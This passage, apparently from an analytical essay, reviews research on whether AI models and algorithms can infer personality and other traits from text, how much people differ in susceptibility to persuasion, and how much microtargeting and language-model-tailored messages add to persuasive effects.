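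Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. Some of their participants said aloud whatever came into their heads, and others recorded daily video diaries. Seven commercial models scored the resulting text. The scores matched participants' self-reports about as well as, or better than, judgements by people who know them usually do. The average of all seven models' scores did best, as one would expect if the models make partly different mistakes.

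Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues asked everyone the same questions about recent events, and the answers may have revealed more about people's circumstances than their character. They also removed punctuation and common words such as "I" and "not" from the transcripts before giving them to the models, which makes the text harder to understand and discards part of a person's style. Their questionnaire was very short, and they used small or cheap versions of the models. The poor result is therefore weak evidence that conversation reveals little about personality.

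A chatbot can also ask its own questions. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which 600 Americans chatted with GPT-4. When the chatbot was instructed to assess their personality, its ratings correlated with their scores on a 60-item questionnaire at about 0.44 on average. It did worst when it acted as an ordinary assistant. People seem to reveal more about their personality when the chatbot is trying to assess it, so an AI system that talks to its targets could assess their personality more accurately than one that only reads their old messages.

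*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) extended this work with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each participant had 20 short conversations on subjects such as where they would like to travel or how they had handled a recent mistake. A second model then read all the transcripts and scored the person. The correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ran from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. These would be impressive in a larger study, but with only 33 participants they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.46 correlation for openness, for example, runs from about 0.14 to 0.69. The paper also calls the two methods "statistically equivalent" for three traits, based on finding no significant difference between average scores. This is a weak test with 33 people, and it doesn't show that the two methods rank people in the same order.

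Not every test has gone well, even with better text. Di Cursi and colleagues used GPT-4 and four small open models to classify each trait as present or absent in essays, Facebook posts and Reddit comments, and found no combination of model and prompt that was consistently reliable. Detailed trait descriptions made the models label traits as present too often. Training still helps. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, zero-shot models did worst at scoring people's written answers, and agreement with self-reports rose as the researchers used more sophisticated models and adapted them more closely to the task.

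These tests lag behind current models. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* announced a study in November 2026 that still used models such as ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Newer models may well do better, especially when they can ask questions. But with a fixed set of posts, how much the posts reveal may limit accuracy, however capable the model is.

### Is the questionnaire to blame?

All these correlations compare a prediction with a questionnaire score, which is itself imperfect because people answer carelessly, or differently on a bad day. If a test is very noisy, even someone who knew everyone's true personality could not predict the scores exactly.

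There is a standard correction for this. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from stable differences between people instead of chance. One estimate of it is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. If the noise is random, then

correlation with the real trait = correlation with the score ÷ √reliability.

Kosinski and colleagues used a 20-item questionnaire whose reliability for openness was only 0.50. Even a perfect measure of openness would therefore have a correlation of just 0.71 (√0.50) with the questionnaire scores. The predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with those scores, which implies a correlation of 0.61 (0.43/0.71) with openness itself. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that, for this trait, a person's Likes are roughly as informative as the test. That is fair, but in good part because the test was so unreliable.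 For the other traits, the predictions did only about half as well as a retest.

For a typical correlation of 0.3, the correction gives 0.42 if the questionnaire's reliability is 0.5, and 0.34 if it is 0.8. The charity's chosen 100 would then average between 0.59 and 0.74 standard deviations above the mean instead of 0.53. The prediction is better but still weak. Questionnaire noise is also least able to explain the low correlations in Peters and Matz, because a 100-item questionnaire averages out much of it. Even if a fifth of the variation in its scores were noise, their average correlation of 0.29 would rise only to 0.32.

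Questionnaire unreliability is a more plausible excuse for the interview study, which used two questions per trait. *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* reports that a similar ten-item questionnaire has a reliability as low as 0.38 when measured by how well the two questions on a trait agree, and at least 0.79 when measured by whether people give the same answers later. Correcting for unreliability would raise the best correlation from the interviews from 0.25 to 0.41 with the first figure, or to 0.28 with the second. The same correction would leave the Llama model's negative correlation negative.

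Questionnaires can have consistent errors as well as random noise. Someone who always describes himself as more hard-working than he is will get the same wrong score twice, and the retest will make the questionnaire look reliable. Peters and Matz had ratings from Facebook friends for 68 of their users. On conscientiousness, the models agreed with the friends more than either agreed with the users themselves. The sample is small, but this hints that some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in how people see themselves. The study by Wright and colleagues gives stronger evidence that models can detect real differences between people, because the models' scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

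### Income, values and the contents of a chat history

Demographic facts such as income are easier to check than personality traits. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding demographic information raised this to as much as 0.49. The Facebook data also improved on predictions from demographics alone, so it contained information about income beyond what age and sex provide. A charity or a fraudster could find a rough estimate of someone's income more useful than one of their agreeableness.

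Values are harder to check, because the person is again the main authority on them. *AI and My Values* (2026) studied how 20 people regarded a model's attempts to extract their values from casual conversations. When asked beforehand, eight said that reading all of a stranger's private messages would amount to knowing that person well, though one of them added that it depends on whom the stranger is writing to. People may likewise show one side of themselves to a chatbot that helps with their work and another to their family.

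Chat histories may nonetheless be the richest footprint yet. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a model drew inferences from up to 100 of each participant's recent ChatGPT conversations, using at most four of the participant's messages from each. The inferences covered health, work, routines, family relationships and goals as well as personality and values. The study examined which inferences users find acceptable and did not test their accuracy. But a model doesn't have to deduce many of these things from subtle clues, as it does with openness, because users reveal them directly when they ask how to cope with a divorce or pay off a debt.

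## How much do people differ in susceptibility, and can it be predicted?

Choosing whom to target helps only if a message affects some people more than others, and the more they differ, the more it can help. Suppose an advertisement raises support for a policy by an average of 3 points on a 100-point scale, because half of the population moves by 6 points and the other half doesn't move at all. An advertiser who can reach only half of the population, but can perfectly identify the people who would move, would raise support by 6 points per person reached, compared with an average of 3 if they chose people at random.

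A real selector's gain also depends on how well information available beforehand predicts differences in people's susceptibility. Most of the evidence on how much people differ comes from studies of political persuasion.

### The case that people move in parallel

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) argues from a series of randomised trials that information changes the views of people on both sides of politics in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. In one experiment, described in a 2019 draft of the book, some participants read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul called for a 14.5% flat tax, and others read nothing. Among those who read nothing, Democrats and Republicans differed by over one point on a seven-point scale in an online sample, and by about 2.5 points in a sample of policy professionals. The article moved both groups toward Paul's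 position by similar amounts, between half a point and one point.

The draft separates a strong and a weak version of the claim. The strong version is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock says this is easy to disprove, because a large enough trial will find that, for example, Democrats move by 3 points and Republicans by 5. He thinks such differences rarely matter in politics. They could still matter for choosing whom to target. If the two parties were the same size, sending the message only to Republicans would raise its average effect from 4 points to 5. The weak version is that information doesn't move some people toward a position and others away from it. Coppock found no such backlash in any of his experiments, though he thinks it has probably happened occasionally.

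Political advertisements show a similar pattern. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 American presidential campaign. Each week, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The campaign advertisements shifted opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which was not clearly different from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, as did people inside and outside the most contested states.

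These results rule out large effects but are less informative about relative differences. The estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans in the favourability experiments was 0.035 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.10. The top of that range is twice the average effect, so the data are compatible with an effect on Democrats and almost none on Republicans.

Equal averages can also hide large differences within each group. Suppose 10% of the people in each party moved by 30 points and everyone else stayed put. Both parties would move by 3 points on average, so a trial comparing them would find no difference. But someone who could identify the responsive 10% and message only them would make each message ten times as effective on average. Coppock's evidence therefore counts mainly against choosing people by party, age, sex, race or education, and less against choosing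 them by something more specific.

Variation between experiments doesn't establish how much people differ in susceptibility either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results differed substantially from study to study, but suggested that this may be due to the topic and the degree of interaction, which are features of the attempt at influence rather than of the people.

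### When campaigns found persuadable voters

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of the authors' own. Their best estimate from the earlier experiments was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate they thought the evidence could support was one in 175. Real campaigns chose the voters in these trials, so the result also suggests that the campaigns' usual targeting methods were not finding persuadable people. In Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, independents were not consistently easier to persuade than other voters.

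Campaigns were more persuasive in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. They could also persuade people many months before a general election, but in the studies that checked, the effect had faded by election day. Kalla and Broockman found only three cases of statistically significant persuasion close to a general election. All three involved an unusual candidate and a heavy investment in finding persuadable voters.

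In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and then wrote only to those who shared its position. Many of them did not realise that the Republican senator disagreed with them. The letters corrected this misunderstanding and reduced his support among recipients by about 4 percentage points. A group can only select voters this way if they answer a survey, and most don't.

In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers criticising the Republican governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters appeared to move toward the Democratic candidate and white voters away from him. The organisation had not foreseen this, and dropped many white voters from its list in response. If the finding is real, it is an exception to the weak version of Coppock's claim, and the campaign gained partly by not contacting "do-not-disturbs", people whom the flyers would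 have moved in the wrong direction.

The third case was the 2016 presidential race in Ohio. The same organisation found no overall effect in its first experiment there, but used the results to pick out voters who seemed more persuadable. Its later canvassing appeared to gain about 2.8 points. This estimate came from comparing how opinions changed among voters who were and were not reached, not from a randomised trial. The same approach had no clear effect in Ohio's Senate race or in two North Carolina races. Across the four races the average gain was about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about one point. Kalla and Broockman think the targeting probably worked, but warn that all three exceptions could be flukes.

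### Personality and susceptibility scales

Personality looks like a good predictor of susceptibility when both are measured by questionnaire. In *The relationship between personality traits and susceptibility to social influence* (2019), Oyibo and Vassileva studied how susceptible 350 people were to three strategies of social influence: social learning (picking up behaviour by watching others), social proof (doing what most people do) and social comparison (measuring oneself against others). People high in neuroticism were more susceptible to all three. People low in openness were more susceptible to social proof and social comparison, and people low in conscientiousness were more susceptible to social learning and social proof. Extraversion and agreeableness did not predict susceptibility to any of the three.

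The models explained 20% to 30% of the variation in susceptibility scores, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.55. But those scores reflect how people describe themselves, not whether a message changed them. People who tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire may score high on many scales at once, which can create a correlation unrelated to persuasion.

The Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale, or STPS, is a questionnaire about six common persuasion techniques, including reciprocity, scarcity and appeals to authority. For example, people who agree that they always pay back a favour score higher on reciprocity. *Exploring susceptibility measures to persuasion* describes an earlier experiment in which people snacked less between meals if they received messages chosen to fit their STPS scores. This is evidence that the scale can help tailor messages, but it leaves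 open whether the scale can identify which people a fixed message would influence.

The same paper compared scores with behaviour. After completing an extended version of the questionnaire, 302 people saw one of seven messages inviting them to take an optional personality test. One message mentioned that most participants had taken it. About 53% accepted. For each of the five techniques that the researchers could measure reliably, people who accepted did not score significantly higher on the technique used in their message than people who declined. Only 32 to 59 people saw each of these five messages, so the comparisons could have missed a moderate link.

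Across all seven messages, scores for three of the techniques correlated at about 0.1 with accepting. Even this may not reflect susceptibility, because nobody received a plain invitation and the high scorers may have been people who would take an optional test anyway.

Tests with AI systems have been no more encouraging. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a different scale, StP-II, in three experiments. StP-II scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the AI persuaded people. People less inclined to think hard were easier to persuade. Those with more experience in physics, logic or probability answered questions in that field more accurately, but were no better at resisting the AI's arguments. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), no personality trait predicted how much a conversation with an AI system changed people's confidence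 in experts.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test and registered their predictions in advance. They asked 1,523 Americans about four policy proposals. Before answering, most participants talked for three minutes with a language model, which in some cases had instructions to argue for one side. The researchers then checked whether six characteristics affected how far participants' views moved. Five made no reliable difference: trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics and the range of news they followed.

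The sixth was whether the model argued against the person's own party. People moved 6.1 percentage points less when it did, a large difference given that the average effect of the conversations was 3.5 points. But Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted that both groups would move by similar amounts, and the difference in their pilot study was in the opposite direction. The result was also not significant among the models instructed to persuade, after correction for multiple tests. The researchers call it a reversal that needs replication.

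If the finding about party holds up, a selector could use it easily, because party is one of the simpler things to infer about someone. It would not mean that either party is more susceptible in general, since whom to choose would depend on which side the message took. The instructions to the model mattered more than any characteristic of the participants. Models told to argue for a side moved people 10.6 points more than models told to discuss the topic naturally, which had no detectable effect.

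### Predicting susceptibility from behaviour

A selector can also skip personality and look for whatever in people's records predicts their susceptibility. Jovanović (2022) tried this in *Predicting the gullibility of users from their online behaviour*, using the tweets and account data of 159 Twitter users. Some models predicted gullibility better than a simple baseline. However, gullibility was again measured with a questionnaire. Jovanović also tried many models on four datasets about this small group, so some could have beaten the baseline by luck.

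Braca and Dondio (2023), in *Persuasive communication systems*, asked 1,022 people how much statements about the benefits of higher education influenced them. Each statement used a technique such as flattery or an appeal to authority. Their models predicted the answers from personality, demographics and a questionnaire about unhealthy beliefs, such as depending on other people's approval. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 70%. But people may misjudge what influences them, and someone who already valued a degree may have rated every statement highly.

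Deceptive attacks online offer a better test, because researchers can see who gets fooled. In *You are probably not the weakest link*, Heartfield, Loukas and Gan showed people examples of genuine and malicious emails, websites and apps, and asked which were attacks. A first experiment with 4,333 people identified promising predictors, and a second with 315 people examined them in more detail. The resulting models predicted susceptibility with accuracies of 68% and 71%. Useful predictors included how recently people had taught themselves about security, how good they were with computers, and how familiar they were with the platform. The researchers left out personality, partly because treating people differently on that basis could be discriminatory.

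Baseline risk is almost no problem in this setting, because people can't enter a password on a fake login page they never see. Predicting who would fall for the page therefore amounts to predicting its treatment effect. The experiment was easier than real life in one way, because participants knew they were looking for attacks. Someone who could pass the test might still click on a bad link when busy.

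Simple predictors of susceptibility can carry over poorly from one setting to another, as earlier phishing studies reviewed by Heartfield and colleagues show. In a role-play study of 1,001 people, women and people aged 18 to 24 were more susceptible, but in a simulated attack on 10,917 people, women and people aged 18 to 21 were less susceptible. A small study linked high conscientiousness to falling for phishing, whereas Oyibo and Vassileva linked low conscientiousness to being susceptible to social influence.

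### From an inferred trait to a changed mind

A selector who relies on personality has to get through two weak links. The first is between the inferred trait and the real one, where a correlation of about 0.3 is typical. The second is between the real trait and susceptibility. Suppose that correlation is 0.2, which is generous given the evidence above. If nothing else connects the inferred trait with susceptibility, the correlation between them is

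0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

Now suppose that a message moves people by 3 points on average, and that individual effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, or spread, of 3 points. As in the earlier example of agreeableness, the top tenth of a ranking averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the score used to rank people. The average effect of the message on the top tenth is therefore

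3 + 1.75 × 0.06 × 3 ≈ 3.3 points.

| Correlation between ranking and susceptibility | Spread of 0 | Spread of 1 | Spread of 3 | Spread of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (inferred trait) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 (trait known exactly) | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 (a strong direct signal) | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 13.5 |

The table gives the average effect on the top tenth, in points. With a spread of 3, inferring the trait raises this effect by 0.3 points, to 3.3, out of a possible gain of 5.3. Better personality inference would help only a little, since knowing the trait exactly would raise the effect to 4.1. Combining all of the Big Five would raise it from 3.3 to about 3.7, if each trait were equally useful and their predictions were unrelated.

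A spread of 3 may be too high for ordinary political messages. It implies that about 16% of people move in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with Coppock finding no backlash. Still, an improvement from 3 points to 3.3 makes each message 10% more effective, and a large advertiser might pay for that.

### When this understates the danger

The figure of 0.06 depends on the assumption that the inferred trait is related to susceptibility only through the real trait. Without that assumption, with correlations of 0.3 and 0.2, the third could mathematically be anywhere from −0.87 to 0.99. A model that reads someone's messages to assess neuroticism might also detect that the person is lonely or short of money. If those facts predict the response to a particular offer, the model's score could be much more useful than its accuracy on neuroticism suggests. Past responses to similar offers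 might be more useful still. The 0.5 in the table is only illustrative, because none of these studies measured how well such signals predict a treatment effect.

Repeated contact gives a selector another advantage, because the selector can learn from each contact who responds. Sending the same message ten times doesn't by itself increase the advantage. Even if the effects added up perfectly, the top tenth would move by 33 points and the average person by 30, which is the same 10% difference. In practice the effects also fade, to between a third and a half of their original size after ten days, according to Coppock.

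Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are highly susceptible. Each of them has a 50% chance of replying to a message, while everyone else has a 5% chance. After one message, about 50 susceptible people and 45 others reply. If the sender writes again only to those 95, and the chances stay the same, about 25 susceptible people and two others reply. Susceptible people make up 10% of the original group but over 90% of those who reply twice, and the sender needed no information about personality to find them. The sender has missed three-quarters of the susceptible people, but may not mind if messages cost little to send.

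Averages are also a poor guide when a few people are extremely susceptible. Suppose a certain approach would persuade one person in 100 to hand over their savings and have no effect on anyone else. In a population of 10,000, a random 1,000 people would include about ten of the 100 who are at risk. If the scores used to rank people follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.06 with being at risk, those 100 people score about 0.6 standard deviations higher than everyone else on average. The 1,000 people with the highest scores would then include about 25 of them. Targeting those 1,000 instead of a random 1,000 would make the approach about two and a half times as harmful, whereas the same correlation made a political message 10% more effective. A persuasion experiment with 1,500 participants would include only about 15 people at risk, too few for researchers to learn much about what distinguishes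 them.

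## How much does microtargeting add?

Most experiments on microtargeting send every participant a message and vary which one they get. They measure the gain from tailoring but provide little evidence about the gain from target selection, because the researchers don't choose some people over others. The two gains can be very different. Suppose half of the charity's list are pensioners and half are students, and it has written a letter for each group. Either letter raises sign-ups by 9 percentage points among pensioners and by 1 point among students. Sending each group its own letter then achieves no more than sending everyone the same one, so an experiment on tailoring would find no gain. But if the charity could write to only half of the list, choosing the pensioners would raise sign-ups by 9 points among recipients, compared with 5 points for a random half.

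Much of the public concern about microtargeting comes from Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The firm used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target political advertisements, according to Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed that it had won over voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The firm closed in 2018, after several countries opened investigations. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, think that its early claims were most likely exaggerated and that its impact is hard to establish. An election has no control group, so even a complete record of the firm's advertisements would not show how the same people would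 have voted without them.

### The 2017 Facebook campaigns

Better evidence came from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. They ran three field experiments on Facebook that reached over 3.5 million people, and matched the content of advertisements to people's extraversion or openness. Matched advertisements got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These increases are relative, so if 10 people in 100,000 would buy a product anyway, a 50% increase means five more buyers.

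Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's own algorithms could have produced the differences. An advertiser on Facebook can describe an audience, but the platform picks which members see the advertisement, and it favours people it expects to respond. Platforms offer A/B tests to compare two advertisements, but *The A-B Test Deception* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains that these randomise only certain aspects of delivery, and that the targeting algorithms can show each advertisement to a different mix of users, optimised for that advertisement. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

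A small difference in the mix of people who see each advertisement can have a large effect on click rates. If 10% of an audience are frequent clickers, who click on 5% of the advertisements they see, and everyone else clicks on 0.5%, an advertisement shown to a representative sample has a click rate of 0.95%. Another advertisement shown to a group with 20% frequent clickers has a click rate of 1.4%, which is 47% higher, even though each person is equally likely to click on either advertisement.

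In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but argued that they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The pattern does weaken the objection. If the platform had found people who were more likely to click for only one of the advertisements, that advertisement would have done better in every audience. To produce an apparent matching effect, the platform would have to find likelier clickers for the extraverted advertisement among extraverts and for the introverted one among introverts. That is a more specific bias, but a system that looks for the likeliest responders to each advertisement could produce it. It is therefore uncertain how much of the 40% came from the match.

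Sharp and colleagues went further and suggested that the findings refute the effectiveness of psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues dispute this in *Reply to Sharp et al* (2018). The source of the gain may not matter to a company that plans to run the same advertisements again. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) advises advertisers to keep using A/B tests to predict which advertisement will do best on the same platform with the same settings, but warns them against reading the results as the advertisements' true effects.

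### Picking from ready-made advertisements

Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem, because the researchers control who sees what. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) used them to study political advertising, as described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, over 23,000 participants either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video advertisements about it. The two campaigns concerned an American citizenship bill and universal basic income. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which advertisements would work best on which people.

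In the second phase, the researchers randomly split over 5,000 participants into groups. Some saw the advertisement that had performed best overall, some saw one picked at random, and some saw the one the model picked for them using one to four personal characteristics. A control group saw no advertisement.

Choosing each person's advertisement by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. If the best single advertisement moved opinion by 3 points, targeted advertisements would move it by about 5. Using several characteristics, such as ideology, age and moral values, brought no further benefit. The advantage varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

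One possible reason why more characteristics didn't help is that the estimates became too noisy. If 600 people watch a particular advertisement, dividing them by party leaves about 300 in each of two groups. Dividing them by four characteristics with two values each leaves fewer than 40 in each of 16 groups, which is too few to show which advertisement works best on whom. A campaign with far more data might benefit from dividing people more finely. But David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that political campaigns struggle to get such data, whereas a company can see who bought its product.

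Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, ran a similar experiment in a single day, shortly before the 2020 American presidential election. About 1,400 people each saw one of five real advertisements attacking Joe Biden, picked at random. Jacobs-Harukawa used their answers to train a model to predict a person's opinion of Biden from the advertisement and from traits such as age, race and party. Another 845 people then each saw the advertisement that the model predicted would most lower their opinion of Biden.

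Advertisements chosen by the model, rather than at random, raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 percentage points and reduced the intention to vote for him by 7.1 points among the 586 unaligned voters who had not yet voted. The effect was negligible among Democrats and Republicans. Jacobs-Harukawa attributes 98% of the effect on unaligned voters to matching people with advertisements, and almost none to showing the stronger advertisements more often. The experiment tested three outcomes in three groups of voters, and only these two of the nine results were statistically significant. The two samples also took the survey one after the other instead of being split at random, though checks found no systematic difference between them. The result is promising evidence for matching, but too fragile to show that matching could decide an election.

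### Messages written by language models

A language model can write a new message for each person, so a campaign no longer needs a stock of advertisements to choose from. The first tests used GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, so their results are now a limited guide to what current models can do.

Simchon and colleagues took ten real political advertisements from Facebook and estimated how well each would appeal to people high in openness. In two studies, 1,244 people in Britain rated how persuasive the advertisements were on a five-point scale. For each standard deviation of mismatch between a person's openness and the advertisement's, the rating fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness. For the same mismatch, the rating fell by only 0.03 points with ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 with GPT-3's, and the GPT-3 result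 was not quite statistically significant.

Simchon and colleagues calculated that replacing a typically mismatched advertisement with a perfectly matched one would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, counting people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passes the middle of the scale. The studies did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about politics. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that matched advertisements kept their advantage over mismatched ones even when people received a warning.

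Other early experiments tested ChatGPT's advertisements for consumer goods. In one, 297 people whose personalities the researchers had measured months earlier saw both a generic advertisement and one that ChatGPT had written for their most pronounced trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the personalised version first were willing to pay $117 more than those who saw the generic one first. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about $5 to over $200. For a pair of Nike trainers, the difference was not significant.

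Hackenburg and Margetts ran a much larger test, with 8,587 Americans, and measured opinions directly. Participants gave their age, sex, education, party and other details. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words, each arguing for a position on one of four issues: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. Some people got a message tailored to between one and nine of their attributes, and some got one tailored to attributes they didn't have. Others got a generic message written without personal data, and a control group got no message.

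| Message from GPT-4 | Average shift in support, all four issues (points) | Support for NATO (points) | Sanctions on China (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 | 8.37 | 11.94 |
| Tailored to the person's real attributes | 4.83 | 5.62 | 7.29 |
| Tailored to false attributes | 3.12 | 0.96 | 4.21 |

Overall, tailored and generic messages did not differ significantly. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for the gain from tailoring, so any average benefit was probably small. On NATO and China, tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones. Messages tailored to nine attributes did no better than those tailored to one.

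An ideal persuader could always ignore the personal data and send the generic message, so a loss from tailoring means GPT-4 used the data badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or treated everyone in a group as a stereotype. A more capable model could avoid those mistakes. They also suggest that the strongest argument on an issue may depend little on who is reading it, in which case even a better model would gain little from personal data.

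Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with GPT-4. In one experiment 1,862 Americans answered questions about immigration, and in another 1,819 answered questions about whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 then usually argued against the participant's position. Some participants got a generic message, and others got one based on their demographics and political views. Two other groups had six-turn conversations in which the model either argued directly or encouraged people to explore their own reasons for changing their minds.

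Most of the treatments shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither customisation nor conversation clearly improved on a single generic message. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so they would have detected a doubling of the effect but could easily have missed a 25% improvement. Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise the main argument in each text, and the arguments overlapped strongly across the treatments. Because the customised messages differed mainly in presentation, the experiments mostly tested whether a personal style helps.

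Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate at state colleges by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. The study shows that language models had become more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but not whether tailoring contributed, because it did not compare models that had personal data with models that did not.

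*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested tailoring with real advertisements on the platforms of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Three older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1) wrote advertisements for a newspaper article, each aimed at one of four groups: women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people over 55. One version adapted the tone to the group, another introduced themes associated with it, and a third emphasised the parts of the article most likely to interest it. Each group also saw a version for a general audience and one with an image but no text.

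None of the three kinds of tailoring consistently increased engagement, meaning likes, comments, shares and saves. Adapting the tone significantly reduced engagement among older people, to 14%, compared with 19% for the general version. Engagement with the adapted tone was higher than with the general version among women (27%, compared with 21%) and young adults (26%, compared with 20%). Taken alone, either of those two differences would look too large to be due to chance. But testing three kinds of tailoring in four groups made 12 comparisons, so some could look that large by chance, and Meta's delivery system could have contributed to any of the differences.

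### Why the results conflict

The measured benefit of tailoring messages depends on what they are compared with, and the experiments used different comparisons. Suppose letter A raises sign-ups by 6 points among pensioners and 2 among students, while letter B raises them by 5 and 4. If the two groups are the same size, sending each group its better letter raises sign-ups by an average of 5 points. That is 1.5 points more than sending each group its worse letter, 0.75 more than choosing letters at random, and 0.5 more than sending everyone letter B.

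| Study | Comparison for the tailored message | Outcome | Did tailoring help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz, Kosinski and colleagues | Mismatched or unpersonalised advertisement | Clicks and purchases | Yes, but delivery was not random |
| Simchon and colleagues | Mismatched advertisement | Rated persuasiveness | Slightly |
| Jacobs-Harukawa | Random advertisement | Opinion of Biden and voting intention | Among unaligned voters |
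| Tappin and colleagues | Best single advertisement | Policy opinions | Yes, by up to 70% |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Generic message from GPT-4 | Policy opinions | No |
| Argyle and colleagues | Generic message from GPT-4 | Policy opinions and voting intention | Not detectably |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | General advertisement from a language model | Engagement on Meta | Not consistently |

In Hackenburg and Margetts' results on NATO, messages tailored to people's real attributes did clearly better than messages tailored to false ones, by 4.7 points, but a generic message beat both. A study with only the two tailored groups would have appeared to show a large benefit from personal data. Comparisons with a mismatched message can show that people respond to a match, but they don't show that a campaign would gain by collecting the data.

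Tappin and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with the others, because they did compare tailoring with a strong alternative. The results may differ because of how the messages were chosen. Tappin and colleagues' model used data on how thousands of people responded to each advertisement, whereas GPT-4 was given a list of attributes and had to guess what would work. If so, a language model that could learn from responses to its own messages might gain more from tailoring than these experiments suggest.

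People's ratings of a message are also different from its effect on them. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. With a correlation of that size, people can still rate a message highly without being influenced by it. El Fraihi and colleagues found such gaps when they surveyed 800 people about the advertisements from their field test. Men, women and young adults all preferred the general version, which did not get significantly more engagement on Meta. Older people expected their peers to prefer the version in an adapted tone, which had reduced engagement in their age group. Effects on measured opinions may not extend to behaviour either. Argyle and colleagues cite microtargeting research by Dobber and coauthors in which the results differed for candidate support, party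 support, voting intentions and actual votes.

Tailoring may work better in a conversation, where a model can respond to what the person says. El Fraihi and colleagues report that Salvi and colleagues (2024) found a significant gain from personalisation when language models debated with people. But Argyle and colleagues' conversations were no more persuasive than a single message. Their experiment didn't test whether personal data helps in a conversation, because the model that argued directly always had it. Conversation also makes the distinction between tailored and generic messages less clear. The typical participant in Chen and colleagues' study wrote 68 words, which a model that starts with no data could use to adapt its case.

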